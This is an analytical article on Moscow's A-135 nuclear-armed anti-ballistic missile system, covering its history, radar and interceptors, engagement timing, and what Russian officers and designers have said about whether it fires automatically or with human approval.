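# Automatic firing in Moscow's nuclear missile defence: the A-135 system and its successor

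## Moscow's missile defence and the roles a human can have in firing it

The A-135 is the anti-ballistic missile system that defends Moscow. Soviet engineers designed it in the 1970s and 1980s, and it has been on combat duty since 1995. It fires interceptors, which are missiles designed to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. The interceptors carry nuclear warheads themselves, so that exploding near the target would be enough. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of interceptors now in place at 68.

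Russian officers have said that the A-135 operates in automatic mode in combat because people are too slow. In this mode, a computer carries out the sequence without a human decision at each step, following fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance. The strongest version of the claim is that the Soviet Union built the system to fire nuclear weapons over its own capital with little human involvement.

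Four of the A-135 system's five active launch sites lie about 20 to 25 kilometres from the Kremlin, going by the coordinates in *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, a detailed page by a Cold War enthusiast. The Russian public and press had by 2002 criticised the government for placing nuclear interceptors so near the city, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002).

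### The parts of the system

The centre of the A-135 is the Don-2N, a radar built as a four-sided pyramid near Sofrino, north-east of Moscow. Each face has a round antenna 18 metres across and a smaller square one beside it, and together the faces cover the whole sky around the city. The radar tracks incoming objects and guides the interceptors towards them. According to *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, it is usually on standby, and the crew rely on early-warning radars elsewhere in Russia. Those radars are part of the missile attack warning system, a network of satellites and long-range radars that detects launches and alerts the leadership. *Missile defense in Russia* (Podvig, 2017) also lists a second radar, the Dunay-3U at Chekhov, as part of the A-135's original equipment.

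The command and computing post is part of the Don-2N complex. When trial duty began in 1991, it had four Elbrus-2 computers with ten processors each, together capable of roughly a billion instructions a second. A network of smaller Elbrus-90 machines replaced them in the early 2000s. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* also has images of an engagement (the sequence from assigning an interceptor to a target to the detonation) as seen from the commander's office. The designers therefore gave a human commander a place to watch from, but the images don't show what else the commander can do there.

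The A-135 entered service with two types of interceptor, of which only the short-range 53T6 remains. The long-range 51T6, which NATO calls Gorgon, carried a megaton warhead and was meant to intercept incoming missiles in space about 300 kilometres out, according to the Jamestown Foundation's 1998 news analysis *Confusion Regarding Moscow's Missile Defenses*. The 53T6, or Gazelle, has a much smaller warhead of about 10 kilotons and was meant to intercept any missiles the 51T6 had missed once they entered the atmosphere.

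Published counts of the short-range launchers differ, but 68 has the best support. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005), a website that Podvig runs, used satellite images to count 16 each at Lytkarino and Skhodnya and 12 each at Sofrino, Korolev and Vnukovo. The total matches a design from about 1974, which had four groups of 16 missiles and four more to protect the radar, although the builders later distributed them differently. The US Department of Defense's *Chinese and Russian Missile Defense* also gives 68. The count at the northernmost site is less certain because, as a contributor to the website pointed out, that site lay outside the area of sharp images. The images also can't show whether a closed silo contains a missile.

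ArmsNet, an equipment database, lists the rival figure of 64 beside 36 long-range interceptors. Those add up to 100, the limit set by an arms control treaty, and somebody probably worked backwards from that limit. The same entry also gives 68 interceptors for 2014. The older A-35 system also had 64 interceptors, so the figures are easy to confuse. The figure of 84 is correct only as the total for both types in 1995, when Podvig counts 68 of the 53T6 and 16 of the 51T6.

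### From the A-35 to the A-135

Moscow's first missile defence was the A-35. The Communist Party's Central Committee ordered its development in 1960, according to Air Power Australia, and construction started in 1962 or 1963. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the Soviets planned eight complexes with 128 interceptors and had finished four, with 64 interceptors, by 1969–70. Each interceptor carried a warhead of several megatons. Nuclear explosions, including those of the A-35's own interceptors, could blind its radars, and decoys could defeat the system.

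Engineers had begun work on a replacement in late 1968, and on 10 June 1971 the Soviet Council of Ministers issued a resolution authorising the A-135. The authorised system was much larger than the one that now exists. The plan in *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* has three long-range firing complexes 600 to 800 kilometres from Moscow, with a separate air defence system behind them.

Two arms control agreements then shrank the project. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two areas each, one around the national capital and one around a field of intercontinental missile silos. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres and hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974)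 cut the allowance to one area per country, and the Soviet Union kept Moscow. The designers reworked the A-135 after each agreement. After the first, they confined all its parts to the Moscow region. Without the distant complexes, the system would presumably have to intercept warheads later in their flight, leaving people less time to think.

The treaty limited the number, location and reloading speed of launchers, but not automation in the decision to fire. The word "automatic" occurs in it once, in Article V, which forbids automatic or semi-automatic equipment for rapidly reloading launchers. The limits lapsed when the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). Russia has not visibly added launchers since.

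After trials in the 1980s, the military put the A-135 on trial duty on 11 February 1991. Full combat duty followed in 1995, but sources disagree on the day. The Jamestown Foundation cites a presidential edict of 17 February, while *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* dates the start of the formal alert to 1 December. The edict may have come first, with the crews taking up duty later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and the US Department of Defense give earlier dates, 1986 and 1989 respectively, probably because they count from when the hardware arrived.

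The 51T6 left service in 2003, according to the enthusiast's chronology, and Podvig writes that the system has had only the 53T6 since about 2006. The system's successor, the A-235, was due by the end of 2025, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign that it had entered service.

### Five points at which a person can act

Whether the A-135 fires "automatically" depends on which part of the firing one has in mind. There are five points at which a person could make the difference between an interceptor exploding over Moscow and nothing happening:

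1. Fitting the warhead: technicians mount a nuclear warhead on the interceptor. Analysts think that the warheads are normally in storage, away from the missiles.
2. Giving the enabling order: someone with authority puts the system into a state in which it may fire.
3. Choosing targets: a person or the computer decides which objects on the radar are real warheads and which interceptor goes to which of them.
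4. Approving each shot: a person consents, or refuses to consent, to the launch of a particular interceptor at a particular target.
5. Stopping a shot: a person cancels a launch that the computer has already started, or keeps the warhead from exploding once the interceptor is in the air.

Fitting the warhead is physical work that must be done before an attack arrives. Without a warhead, the interceptor can still leave the silo and the computer can still run its whole program, but there will be no nuclear explosion. An accurate description of the computer is therefore not enough to determine how much control people have over the nuclear weapon.

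The enabling order is harder to define because it can be narrow or broad. A general might give it for a single attack, after the missile attack warning system has reported launches. He might also give it at the start of a crisis and leave it in force for weeks, so that nobody would need to make a decision about the attack that eventually triggers the system. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* describes a change from standby to combat mode, in which sirens sound outside so that staff can take shelter before the radar starts transmitting, and the complex switches to its own generators. This seems a natural point for an enabling order, but the description does not identify who starts the change, and a signal from the warning network could in principle start it without an officer.

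It is also unclear how the order relates to nuclear release, meaning the authorisation, and any codes or physical steps, required before a nuclear warhead can be used. The two could be a single act by one person, or they could be separate, so that an officer at the command post could switch the system to combat mode while the warheads stayed locked.

A computer has its clearest advantage over a person in choosing targets. An attacking missile can release decoys along with its warheads, and the defender has to tell the real warheads from decoys and debris, a task known as discrimination. According to the trade publication Air Recognition, the A-135 can track 100 difficult ballistic targets at once and aim dozens of interceptors at them. No officer could sort and assign that many by hand during an attack. A person may still have a part, for instance by setting beforehand which areas the computer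 should protect first, or by removing a target from its list.

The power to approve a launch differs from the power to stop one in what happens if the officer does nothing. If the system needs approval, an officer who hesitates, faints or loses the telephone line prevents the launch, whereas if the officer can only stop a launch, it goes ahead. The power to stop a launch also depends on the officer having enough time to use it.

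### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation usually sort weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A human is in the loop if the weapon waits for their approval before each shot, and on the loop if the weapon fires by itself but they are watching and can stop it in time. Humans are out of the loop if the weapon fires by itself and nobody can intervene.

In this common usage, the three phrases cover only the engagement, and mainly who or what approves and stops shots. They leave out the fitting of warheads and the enabling order, which matter a great deal for the A-135. Suppose the missiles have their warheads, the warning system reports an attack, and a general orders the A-135 into combat mode. The computer then picks the targets and launches without human approval, though an officer at the command post has a cancel switch. The officer is on the loop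 if there is time to use the switch, and out of the loop otherwise. In both cases, people fitted the warheads, and the general knew of this attack when allowing the system to fire.

If the general had instead given his order a month earlier and gone home, the same computer, program and switch would carry out every step of the engagement as before, and an engineer would describe it in the same words. But no human would have judged the attack itself. Someone who calls the A-135 automatic could mean either arrangement, and most people would find the second far more alarming.

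An operator who must confirm each target is formally in the loop, but if he has only a few seconds and sees only what the computer shows him, his approval adds little to the computer's choice.

Russian technical usage distinguishes an automatic system, which works without people, from an automated one, in which people and machines share the work. An officer who calls the A-135 automated is therefore making a much weaker claim than one who calls it automatic, but an English translation may lose this distinction.

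### The evidence on who fires

Russia keeps the A-135's operating rules secret, so outsiders can't look up which of the five points belong to people. The other available evidence covers those points unevenly. Satellite images can be used to count silos and can help show where warheads might be, but they don't show the command post. Technical descriptions give speeds and distances, which can be used to work out whether a person would have time to approve a shot. Test announcements reveal less. *Russian Tests Anti-Ballistic Missile Interceptor* (Shaikh, 2020) reports that on 26 November 2020 the Defence Ministry announced a successful launch at the Sary Shagan range in Kazakhstan. The announcement is evidence that the missile flies, but it doesn't show how much of the firing sequence the crew ran by hand.

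A few Soviet documents are also public. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) published one from the Katayev archive that describes the missile defence programme as it stood in 1985, including how many missiles its planners expected it to stop.

Testimony from officers and designers is the most direct evidence on automatic mode, but it needs care because even the most senior people have contradicted each other about this system. In February 1998 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Vladimir Yakovlev, said that the nuclear umbrella over Moscow would open again after minor modifications. Within days the defence minister, Igor Sergeev, said that "there is not now and never will be a nuclear umbrella above Moscow". The Jamestown Foundation took this to mean that perhaps only the A-135's radar had ever gone on alert.

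Kristensen and colleagues have low confidence in their outside estimates of the number of Russia's defensive nuclear warheads. They also warn that governments and analysts repeat one another's numbers, sometimes without readers knowing. Claims about automatic firing can spread in the same way, so it matters who first made each one and whether that person had worked on the system.

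## How an interception runs, and how much time it leaves for a decision

An A-135 engagement starts with a warning from a satellite or a distant radar and, if it succeeds, ends with a nuclear explosion about 30 kilometres above the Moscow region. Public knowledge of the steps in between comes from memoirs, technical compilations and visitors' reports.

O'Connor (2009), in *Russian/Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, gives the shortest account of an interception and calls it theoretical. A warning radar identifies an incoming target and sends its track to the command centre, which forwards it to the Don-2N. The system then fires its 51T6 interceptors, followed by the 53T6s. Now that the 51T6 has been retired, the 53T6 has to make every interception, inside the atmosphere. O'Connor's list mentions no people, but it describes what the equipment does, so the omission is weak evidence about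 who gives orders.

The most detailed account of the launch is Missilery.info's *Anti-missile ORS-1/53T6 of ABM complex А-135/ RTC-181 "Amur" /5G60*, a machine-translated compilation from Russian sources. It states that "combat control of the interception complex is fully automatic". This statement appears among details of the data links between the radar, the command post and the silos, so it probably describes how an engagement is run rather than the decision to begin one. The translation may also have blurred the Russian distinction between automatic and automated.

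### From the first warning to a tracked target

Satellites in the missile attack warning system watch for the hot exhaust of a launch, and long-range radars then pick up the missile in flight. The Don-2N radar was designed to use their tracks to find the missile, then track it itself and guide interceptors to it, according to V. N. Moiseenko (Моисеенко) in *Воспоминания об истории КБ системного программирования*, a memoir of the design bureau that wrote the Don-2N's software. Moiseenko became the bureau's director in 1973.

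The designation greatly reduces the number of directions the radar has to search. At the wavelength of 7.5 centimetres given in *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, an antenna 18 metres across has a beam about a quarter of a degree wide. One face of the radar would have to point that beam in roughly 80,000 directions to search a quarter of the sky once, but in only 1,600 if a warning radar had narrowed the search to a patch ten degrees square. Without that help, the crew could limit the search to a strip above the horizon, where missiles would first come into view, but they would have to keep the radar transmitting all the time. In peacetime it runs at low power, according to Missilery.info.

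A person has the most to add at this stage, because somebody has to judge whether the warning is real. A computer can check that two sensors agree, but it is less able to judge whether an attack is plausible at the time, or whether a single missile is the start of a war or a mistake. The quality of the warning has also varied. Weitz (2011), in *Tour of Russia's Missile Defense Facilities*, recalls that in the 1990s many of Russia's warning radars were in newly independent countries and it had too few satellites in orbit. Both Russians and foreigners worried that Moscow might detect an attack that was not happening.

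The Don-2N tracks objects automatically once it has found them. Each face can form 30 beams at once and steers them electronically, with no moving parts. Computers schedule the beams, fit a path to each object's successive echoes and predict where it will be some seconds later. According to Missilery.info, the original errors were 200 metres in distance and 0.06 degrees in elevation, and modernisation cut them to 100 metres and 0.02 to 0.04 degrees.

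According to Moiseenko, the radar had one ten-processor Elbrus computer and the command post, in the same building, had another. This suggests that one machine controlled the radar's beams and tracked targets while the other managed the battle. The enthusiast's count of four Elbrus-2 machines would fit if each job had a spare, but that is a guess. Sources also disagree on the Elbrus-2's speed. Missilery.info lists 125 million operations a second, half the enthusiast's figure, compared with 15 million for the Elbrus-1 on which testing began. The Elbrus-90micro machines presumably took over the same calculations. Missilery.info also mentions work on the radar's combat algorithms, so the rules have probably changed since the 1980s in ways outsiders can't check.

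The station has a large staff. SpaceDaily's *Moscow's air defense registered a dozen missile launches in 2016* (2017) quotes the Defence Ministry's press service as saying that more than 200 radar operators go on duty every day. Military Review's *Our rocket, one might say, will hit a fly in space*, an undated report of a visit, describes a crew that works around the clock, analysing the space and electronic situation and controlling the station's equipment. In a battle these people could notice jamming or bring a standby unit into use. They might also choose where to concentrate the radar's power, because the site can run only two of the four faces at full power at once, by the enthusiast's estimate.

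### Sorting the targets and assigning the interceptors

Soviet engineers used the term "complex ballistic target" for a warhead travelling with decoys and other penetration aids. In space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow the same path, because there is no air to slow the balloon. The radar can compare how objects reflect its signal and whether they tumble, but an attacker can design decoys with this in mind.

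Air drag is a better way to tell a warhead from a decoy. An object's deceleration is roughly ρv²/2β, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, and β the object's mass divided by its effective frontal area. For example, if a warhead with a β of 5,000 kilograms per square metre and a light decoy with a β of 5 are both moving at 7 kilometres a second at a height of 80 kilometres, the warhead slows by about 0.1 metres per second every second, and the decoy by about 90. Within two seconds the decoy is about 180 metres behind, a gap comparable with the radar's published error in distance. At 100 kilometres the air is about thirty times thinner and the difference is much harder to measure. A heavier decoy, with a β of 500, would look like a warhead until it had fallen to a height of perhaps 60 kilometres.

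People shaped this sorting years earlier, when they decided what the computer should accept as a warhead. Moiseenko writes that Argun, an earlier radar at the Sary Shagan range, measured the radar signatures of Soviet missiles and of the elements of complex ballistic targets. According to Missilery.info, the designers used measurements from another radar there, Neman-P, to test additional methods of target selection for the A-135.

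Assigning interceptors is a scheduling problem. For each target, the computer must find an intercept point, a silo from which an interceptor can reach that point, and a launch time. A data network connects the silos to the radar and the command post, which may be up to 100 kilometres away. According to Missilery.info, the system could guide 36 interceptors at once before modernisation, 20 of them 53T6s.

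Operators regularly train against simulated attacks in real time, using programs that vary the flight paths and the numbers of warheads and decoys. Such regular training suggests that they have tasks during a battle, though these could be as modest as watching for faults.

### Launch, guidance and detonation

Missilery.info describes the last moments before launch, apparently based on test-range practice. After a command enables missile preparation, the central station calculates when the missile must launch and which way it must turn after leaving the silo. The station updates the direction during the countdown, and the missile's autopilot stores the latest values when the missile accepts the launch signal. The preparation command, which a computer could issue, applies to a particular missile and is separate from an order enabling the whole system.

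The silo's 25-tonne cover moves aside in a fraction of a second, and the designers required the missile to leave within one second of the start command. The engine then burns for four seconds, with poor or no radio contact, so the autopilot follows its stored instructions. Early test missiles had their antennas at the rear, where hot ionised gas blocked the signal, and engineers had no reliable control link until the 17th launch. They solved the problem by moving the antennas.

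After the engine stops, the radar locates the missile using replies from its transponder. Computers on the ground compare the missile's position with that of the target warhead and transmit corrections, which the missile makes with small gas jets. With this method, called radio-command guidance, the missile needs no seeker of its own to find the warhead. Near the end of the flight, the front section with the nuclear charge separates and can no longer steer.

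An officer could cancel a shot before the launch signal, but for the next four seconds he would have no reliable way to stop it. After that, he might be able to send an order over the command link to keep the interceptor's warhead from exploding, though published descriptions don't make clear whether such an order exists. On a 40-kilometre flight, he would have only another five to nine seconds to send it.

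It is also unclear whether the ground station or a device on board the interceptor triggers the explosion. A person certainly can't time it, because an interceptor travelling at 5.5 kilometres a second and a warhead travelling at 7 get 125 metres closer every hundredth of a second when they meet head-on.

### Why command guidance led to nuclear warheads

The Don-2N radar's original angular error of 0.06 degrees amounts to about 40 metres at 40 kilometres and more than 300 metres at 300 kilometres. Some of the error cancels out because the same radar measures both the interceptor and the target, but what remains can still make the interceptor miss. In a 1982 test, a 53T6 passed about 50 metres from a real ballistic target at a range of 40 kilometres, which Missilery.info considers close enough to destroy it. That may well be true for an interceptor with a nuclear warhead, but one that has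 to strike its target would have missed.

An interceptor guided by commands from the ground did not strictly need a nuclear warhead. O'Connor describes an experimental Soviet interceptor, the V-1000, which was also guided by commands from the ground and destroyed the warhead of an R-12 missile in March 1961. The V-1000's warhead was conventional, with 16,000 tungsten-carbide balls packed in explosive, and burst into a disc of fragments. But this was a test-range trial against a medium-range missile.

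The A-35's designers at first planned a small nuclear warhead. According to O'Connor, they ended up with one megaton so that the interceptor could work with less accuracy. The same reasoning helps explain why the A-135's long-range interceptor, the 51T6, had a much larger warhead than its short-range one. The 51T6 met its targets far from the radar, where errors were larger, and in space, where there was no air to carry a blast wave.

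Decoys gave the designers a second reason to use a nuclear charge. Weitz points out that a nuclear explosion can destroy an incoming warhead together with the decoys around it, while an interceptor that must hit its target has to identify the warhead first. The nuclear charge thus makes up for the computer and radar's imprecise aim and limited ability to tell warheads from decoys, but it also makes a mistaken launch far more serious. The accuracy needed for a conventional warhead may have been close even then, since engineers fired five 53T6s in 1989 and 1990 in a programme for a non-nuclear fragmentation warhead.

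### Whether the radar can fight without outside warning

O'Connor, Moiseenko and the enthusiast's page all say that the Don-2N relies on other radars to direct its search, but other accounts call it autonomous. Military Review says that in a missile attack it can fight "in an autonomous mode, regardless of the external situation". SpaceDaily, carrying a story from the Russian agency Sputnik, says that it can operate autonomously if it loses contact with its command and control centre. These accounts of autonomy could suggest that the radar can find targets and start fighting on its own.

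The details support a weaker reading. Military Review explains the station's autonomy by its independent power and water, refrigeration equipment, repair units and food stocks. These could keep a crew going after an attack had cut the mains, but they would not help the crew find a warhead. SpaceDaily's sentence also appears almost word for word in online reference works, so it does not count as independent confirmation. It is also unclear which connection the sentence means. The A-135's command post is inside the radar building, so a broken link to a command centre would presumably be a link to some higher headquarters, not to the warning radars.

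The accounts can therefore all be true. The Don-2N can search the sky by itself, and it does so in its other job of tracking satellites and debris. Without a message from the warning network, it would have less notice and use more power. It would also have to be transmitting already, or somebody would have to switch it on from standby for another reason.

Losing the link to headquarters is a harder problem than losing the warning data. If the crew need an order from above, they are not allowed to fire once the line is dead, even if the station has its own electricity and a working radar. The alternative is that someone authorised them in advance to fire without an order. Descriptions of the hardware can't show which arrangement Russia has chosen.

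### A timing example with round numbers

The calculations below are illustrations. They assume a straight path and constant speed, and several of the inputs are guesses.

The more generous figures for the Don-2N radar's range run from 2,000 to 3,700 kilometres. A warhead moving at 7 kilometres a second covers the shorter distance in just under five minutes and the longer in just under nine. The longer distance may be the source of Missilery.info's "notification time" of up to nine minutes. A real warhead moves more slowly near the top of its arc, which would add a little time. But the horizon hides a warhead 3,700 kilometres away if it is at an altitude of less than about 1,000 kilometres, and Missilery.info's main figure for the radar's range against ballistic targets is only 1,200 to 1,500 kilometres. At that range, the radar would give about three to three and a half minutes' warning.

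The end of the flight leaves much less time. Suppose the computer can tell warheads from decoys only below 100 kilometres, the interceptor must meet the warhead at 30 kilometres, and the warhead descends at 25 degrees to the horizontal. The warhead travels 70 ÷ sin 25°, or about 166 kilometres, between those heights, which takes 24 seconds. An interceptor that flies 40 kilometres at an average of 3 kilometres a second needs 13 of those seconds. That leaves between 10 and 11 seconds to sort the objects, assign the interceptor and get anyone's consent.

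An average of 3 kilometres a second is probably too slow for the 53T6. According to Missilery.info, the missile reaches its top speed of 5.5 kilometres a second after four seconds and climbs to 30 kilometres in six. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a missile that gained speed evenly would need about seven and a half seconds to cover 30 kilometres. It would cover 40 kilometres in a little over nine seconds if air drag did not slow it.

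The table changes one assumption at a time. The times are rounded separately, so some rows are a second out.

| Assumption changed | Warhead's time to the meeting point | Interceptor's flight | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 s | 13 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor reaches 5.5 km/s in 4 s and holds it | 24 s | 9 s | 14 s |
| Warhead descends at 15 degrees | 39 s | 13 s | 25 s |
| Warhead descends at 40 degrees | 16 s | 13 s | 2 s |
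| Sorting works only below 80 km | 17 s | 13 s | 4 s |
| Sorting works only below 60 km | 10 s | 13 s | None (3 s too late) |
| Interceptor has to fly 80 km | 24 s | 27 s | None (3 s too late) |

The angle of descent and the quality of the decoys affect the time left for a decision more than the interceptor's speed does. Where the table shows no time left, either the interceptor must launch before the computer can reliably identify the warhead, or the defenders must let the warhead descend further before intercepting it.

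The assumption about sorting also matters most for the human role. If the radar could recognise the warhead in space, at a height of 300 kilometres, the same calculation would leave about 78 seconds. A single missile without decoys would hardly need sorting, and an officer could have minutes to consider it. The interceptor's reach matters too. Anatoly Basistov, the A-135's general designer, said after the state trials that the 53T6 could hit targets at three times the height for which the military had certified it. That would be 90 kilometres instead of 30, and a warhead takes only three or four seconds to fall from 100 kilometres to 90. To use the extra height, the system would have to choose its targets before the air had separated the decoys from the warheads.

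### What a person could do in the time

Several minutes are enough for an enabling order. A duty officer can telephone a superior, report what the warning network has detected and receive an answer, provided that the superior is at hand and the procedure is short. A Russian general told Weitz in 2011 that the radar's command and control system runs automatically once the General Staff authorises it, and there would be time for such an order. Starting the radar takes up little of that time. The enthusiast estimates that people outside have 15 to 20 seconds to take shelter between the siren and the first transmission.

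Ten seconds is not enough time for an officer to approve each shot in a serious attack. If 20 interceptors had to launch in that time, the officer would have half a second for each and no way to check the computer's choice. The officers who say that people are too slow therefore have a good case, though it would be weaker if only one missile were coming.

An officer could avoid having to decide within the ten seconds by approving a target minutes ahead, while it was still in space, and leaving the computer to fire when the time came. But he would then be approving shots at objects that might turn out to be balloons. He could also give a single consent for the whole group, but that would be hard to distinguish from a late enabling order. Stopping all firing with one switch is more realistic than choosing among targets, because it takes only one decision. But an officer who had no reason to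 doubt the computer before the last ten seconds would be unlikely to find one in that time.

### Missiles with a short flight

In the 1980s the United States deployed the Pershing II, a medium-range missile with a manoeuvring warhead, in Western Europe. According to Missilery.info, Soviet engineers modified the A-135 between 1984 and 1987 to track such warheads, and concluded from tests in 1987 that it could destroy them.

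The Pershing II reduced the time available for an enabling order. This estimate assumes that an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to reach Moscow and a Pershing II takes 10, and that the warning network takes two minutes to confirm the launch and the final engagement takes half a minute. That leaves about 27 minutes for an order against the intercontinental missile and about seven against the Pershing II. If it takes five minutes to find the right person and explain the situation, about 22 minutes remain to reconsider in the first case and about two in the second.

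A missile with a shorter range flies more slowly, so the last seconds do not shrink in the same way. At an assumed 4 kilometres a second, a warhead would take 41 seconds to cover the 166 kilometres that took 24 seconds in the main example. But a manoeuvring warhead can leave its predicted path, so the computer has to keep revising the meeting point. An approval given early may therefore be for an interception that is no longer possible.

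The United States scrapped the Pershing II under a treaty signed in 1987, but a missile fired from a submarine near Russia could arrive about as quickly. Weapons this fast give commanders a reason to issue a standing enabling order early in a crisis, so that the defence would not depend on a quick telephone call.

Whether Soviet or Russian commanders ever did this depends on their rules, which we can't infer from the speed of a warhead. Seven minutes are enough for a general to give an order, but the rules may not require one. Nor does a shortage of time prove that the computer may fire without approval. A cautious government could require human approval for every nuclear launch and accept that some warheads would get through while the officer was deciding.

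## What officers, designers and veterans have said about automatic operation

People who built or commanded Moscow's missile defence would know whether its rules require a human order before it fires. Several of them have described the system in public, but they have said much more about its computers than about the orders its crews receive.

### What the builders recalled

Soviet designers wanted a missile defence that could operate automatically even before they started on the A-135. Nikolai Ostapenko, a deputy chief designer of the A-35 who led the design of Argun from 1965, described that earlier project in *Исповедь Главного конструктора* ("A Chief Designer's Confession"), an interview that Boris Malashevich apparently recorded in 2003. Ostapenko had planned Argun as a complete firing complex with its own interceptors, guidance radar and command post, but it ended up as a measuring radar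 at Sary Shagan. It was supposed to follow up to 100 elements of a complex ballistic target and guide 24 interceptors at once. Ostapenko says the design provided for fully automated control, from detecting targets to destroying them.

Nobody found out whether this would work, because the radio industry ministry stopped paying for Argun's interceptor and its five new computers. With older computers, the radar could follow only 13 elements. Ostapenko declined to discuss the A-135 because he had taken no part in creating it. But the ministry had formed the A-135's design team in 1970 from the larger part of the bureau where he worked, so the team's engineers had probably developed the same ambition there.

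Ostapenko also briefly describes the role people played in an automatic test. In System A, the experimental system that preceded the A-35, computers controlled the equipment for the first time as well as doing calculations. The successful test of 4 March 1961 nevertheless began with a ban on radio transmissions, followed by a computer failure. After that, people read on a display board that the interceptor had launched and then that the target had been destroyed. So somebody could delay the test by keeping the radars silent. This is normal on a test range and only a weak guide to how a crew would behave in a war.

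Moiseenko, whose bureau wrote the Don-2N radar's software, recalls that programming for Argun began in April 1973 with a group of enthusiasts, most of whom had left university a year or two earlier. Their software passed its design tests by March 1974. It had to synchronise two computer installations with two radars as the radars tracked a target made up of many objects. These programmers later formed the core of the bureau that worked on the Don-2N.

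The armed forces had programmers too. General V. M. Smirnov writes that the headquarters of Yuri Votintsev, the first commander of the Soviet missile and space defence troops, had a department for combat algorithms and programs, as did every unit under it. His account appears in *Зона ответственности – ракетно-космическая оборона страны* (2019), a volume for Votintsev's centenary. The departments' name suggests that officers checked the rules the industry delivered, and perhaps changed them.

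Votintsev retired in August 1986, more than four years before the A-135 went on trial duty, and Moiseenko's recollections end in 1988. Neither man was in post when the army wrote the instructions for the crews on full combat duty. Smirnov, who commanded these troops from 1992 to 2001, was in post then and must have known who could order the system to fire. He says secrecy kept Votintsev from being a public figure, and it presumably also limited what Smirnov himself could publish.

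Yevgeny Gavrilin, another veteran of the development work, supports the argument from speed. In *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны* (2008), he writes that the state had to coordinate the projects so closely partly because the combat cycle was so short. He also lists very complex real-time systems of "automatic control" among the programme's technical achievements. Gavrilin was writing a history for specialists, years before the radio interviews that made the claim known abroad.

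Dmitry Zimin was much less impressed by what the system could do. He had been a deputy chief designer of the Don-2N radar and spent 25 years developing its antenna, and had since founded the mobile telephone company Beeline. He told Alexander Grek in an interview for the Russian *Popular Mechanics* (2002) that every system can handle only so many targets, and that with one too many Moscow would be gone. He called defence against a massed attack an unsolvable problem, but did not think this applied to single unauthorised launches.

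Zimin's view weakens the argument for firing without human involvement. That argument rests on a massed attack, in which he says the defence would fail anyway. The defence might stop a single stray missile, and an officer could have minutes to think in that situation. The designers could reply that a crew can't be sure at the first warning how many missiles will follow. They also had to write one program for both situations, and it had to be fast enough for a massed attack.

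### What serving officers told the press

The general who spoke to Weitz in 2011 said the system could run automatically only with the General Staff's authorisation. In later statements, named officers do not mention the General Staff.

Colonel Andrei Cheburin commanded the missile defence division of the 1st Air Defence Army, which operates the A-135. He gave at least three interviews in the winter of 2015–16, which reached English readers through the Russian agency Sputnik. In November 2015 he told the radio station Russian News Service that the system would stay ahead of new threats for decades. Sputnik's *Moscow's Missile Shield Will Last for Decades to Come* reports his claim that a "homing system" guarantees the destruction of every target, but includes no comment from him on automation.

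In an interview reported on 30 November, Cheburin called the defence "a complex automated network" of information and weapon systems, directly linked to the networks for early warning and for monitoring space, according to Sputnik's *Impenetrable Shield* (2015). He also said the forces under his command were responsible for the readiness of the whole system. This means people keep the equipment in working order, but it doesn't establish who decides to use it.

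The best-known statement came in January 2016, when Cheburin spoke on the radio station Echo of Moscow. Sputnik's *Super Brain* quotes him as saying that the system needs a fraction of a second to determine the type of an incoming warhead and pick the missile to destroy it. "The whole system works in automatic mode", he said, because the human brain is too slow to "figure all this out" in that time.

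Cheburin's explanation is narrower than his claim. "All this" refers to the two tasks he had just named, identifying the warhead and picking the interceptor. A person's slowness at those tasks is a good reason to give them to a computer, but not to let the computer decide whether the country is under attack, and Cheburin did not say that it does. He may have meant "the whole system" literally, or just all the equipment that takes part in an engagement.

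The fraction of a second is plausible for the calculation alone, but it leaves out any wait for air drag to separate the decoys from the warheads.

A year later, on 28 January 2017, Colonel Ilgar Tagiyev of the Aerospace Forces spoke on the same station. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, he said that in the event of a real launch the system would perform its hardest tasks in automatic mode: finding the target, picking out the real warheads among many false ones, and intercepting and destroying them. TASS paraphrased this part of his remarks, so the exact words may be the agency's.

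Tagiyev also said that the crews had held more than 750 training sessions during 2016, about two a day, in which they practised detecting and tracking missiles, analysing complex targets and aiming interceptors. The aiming practice can be consistent with his account that the computer does the aiming. Soldiers often describe what their equipment does as something the crew does, so the crews may have watched the computer aim during a simulated attack. They may equally have practised a manual procedure for use when part of the automatic equipment fails. Two sessions a day do show that the army wants trained people at the consoles.

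Major General Sergei Grabchuk, commander of the missile defence forces, told the Defence Ministry's newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, that if a missile is heading for Moscow, the warning system passes on the target data and the missile defence "begins its combat cycle". He said the whole combat operation takes "several dozen minutes", but the battle itself can last less than a minute. DefenceTalk carried an undated English account of the interview.

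Grabchuk does not mention automatic mode in this account or say who permits firing. He gives the length of the operation as several dozen minutes, which is about the flight time of an intercontinental missile, so he seems to count from launch. That would leave time for telephone calls and an order. He also says the system selects targets at ranges of several thousand kilometres and constantly revises the selection afterwards. An officer could therefore see a provisional list of targets some minutes before the computer had to fire, although the list might still contain decoys.

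### "Automatic" and "automated"

Russian uses *avtomaticheskii* ("automatic") for a system that works without people and *avtomatizirovannyi* ("automated") for one in which people and machines share the work. The usual Russian name for a military command network with operators at its terminals is an "automated control system". In English the two words are nearly synonyms, so a hurried translator may not preserve the distinction.

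On this reading, Cheburin did not contradict himself between November and January. The A-135 can be an automated system, with several hundred people working in it, and still have an automatic mode that the crew switches on for combat, much as an airliner's pilots share the work with the aircraft and let the autopilot steer for part of the flight. Sputnik does not give his Russian words, so it is uncertain whether he used a different adjective each time.

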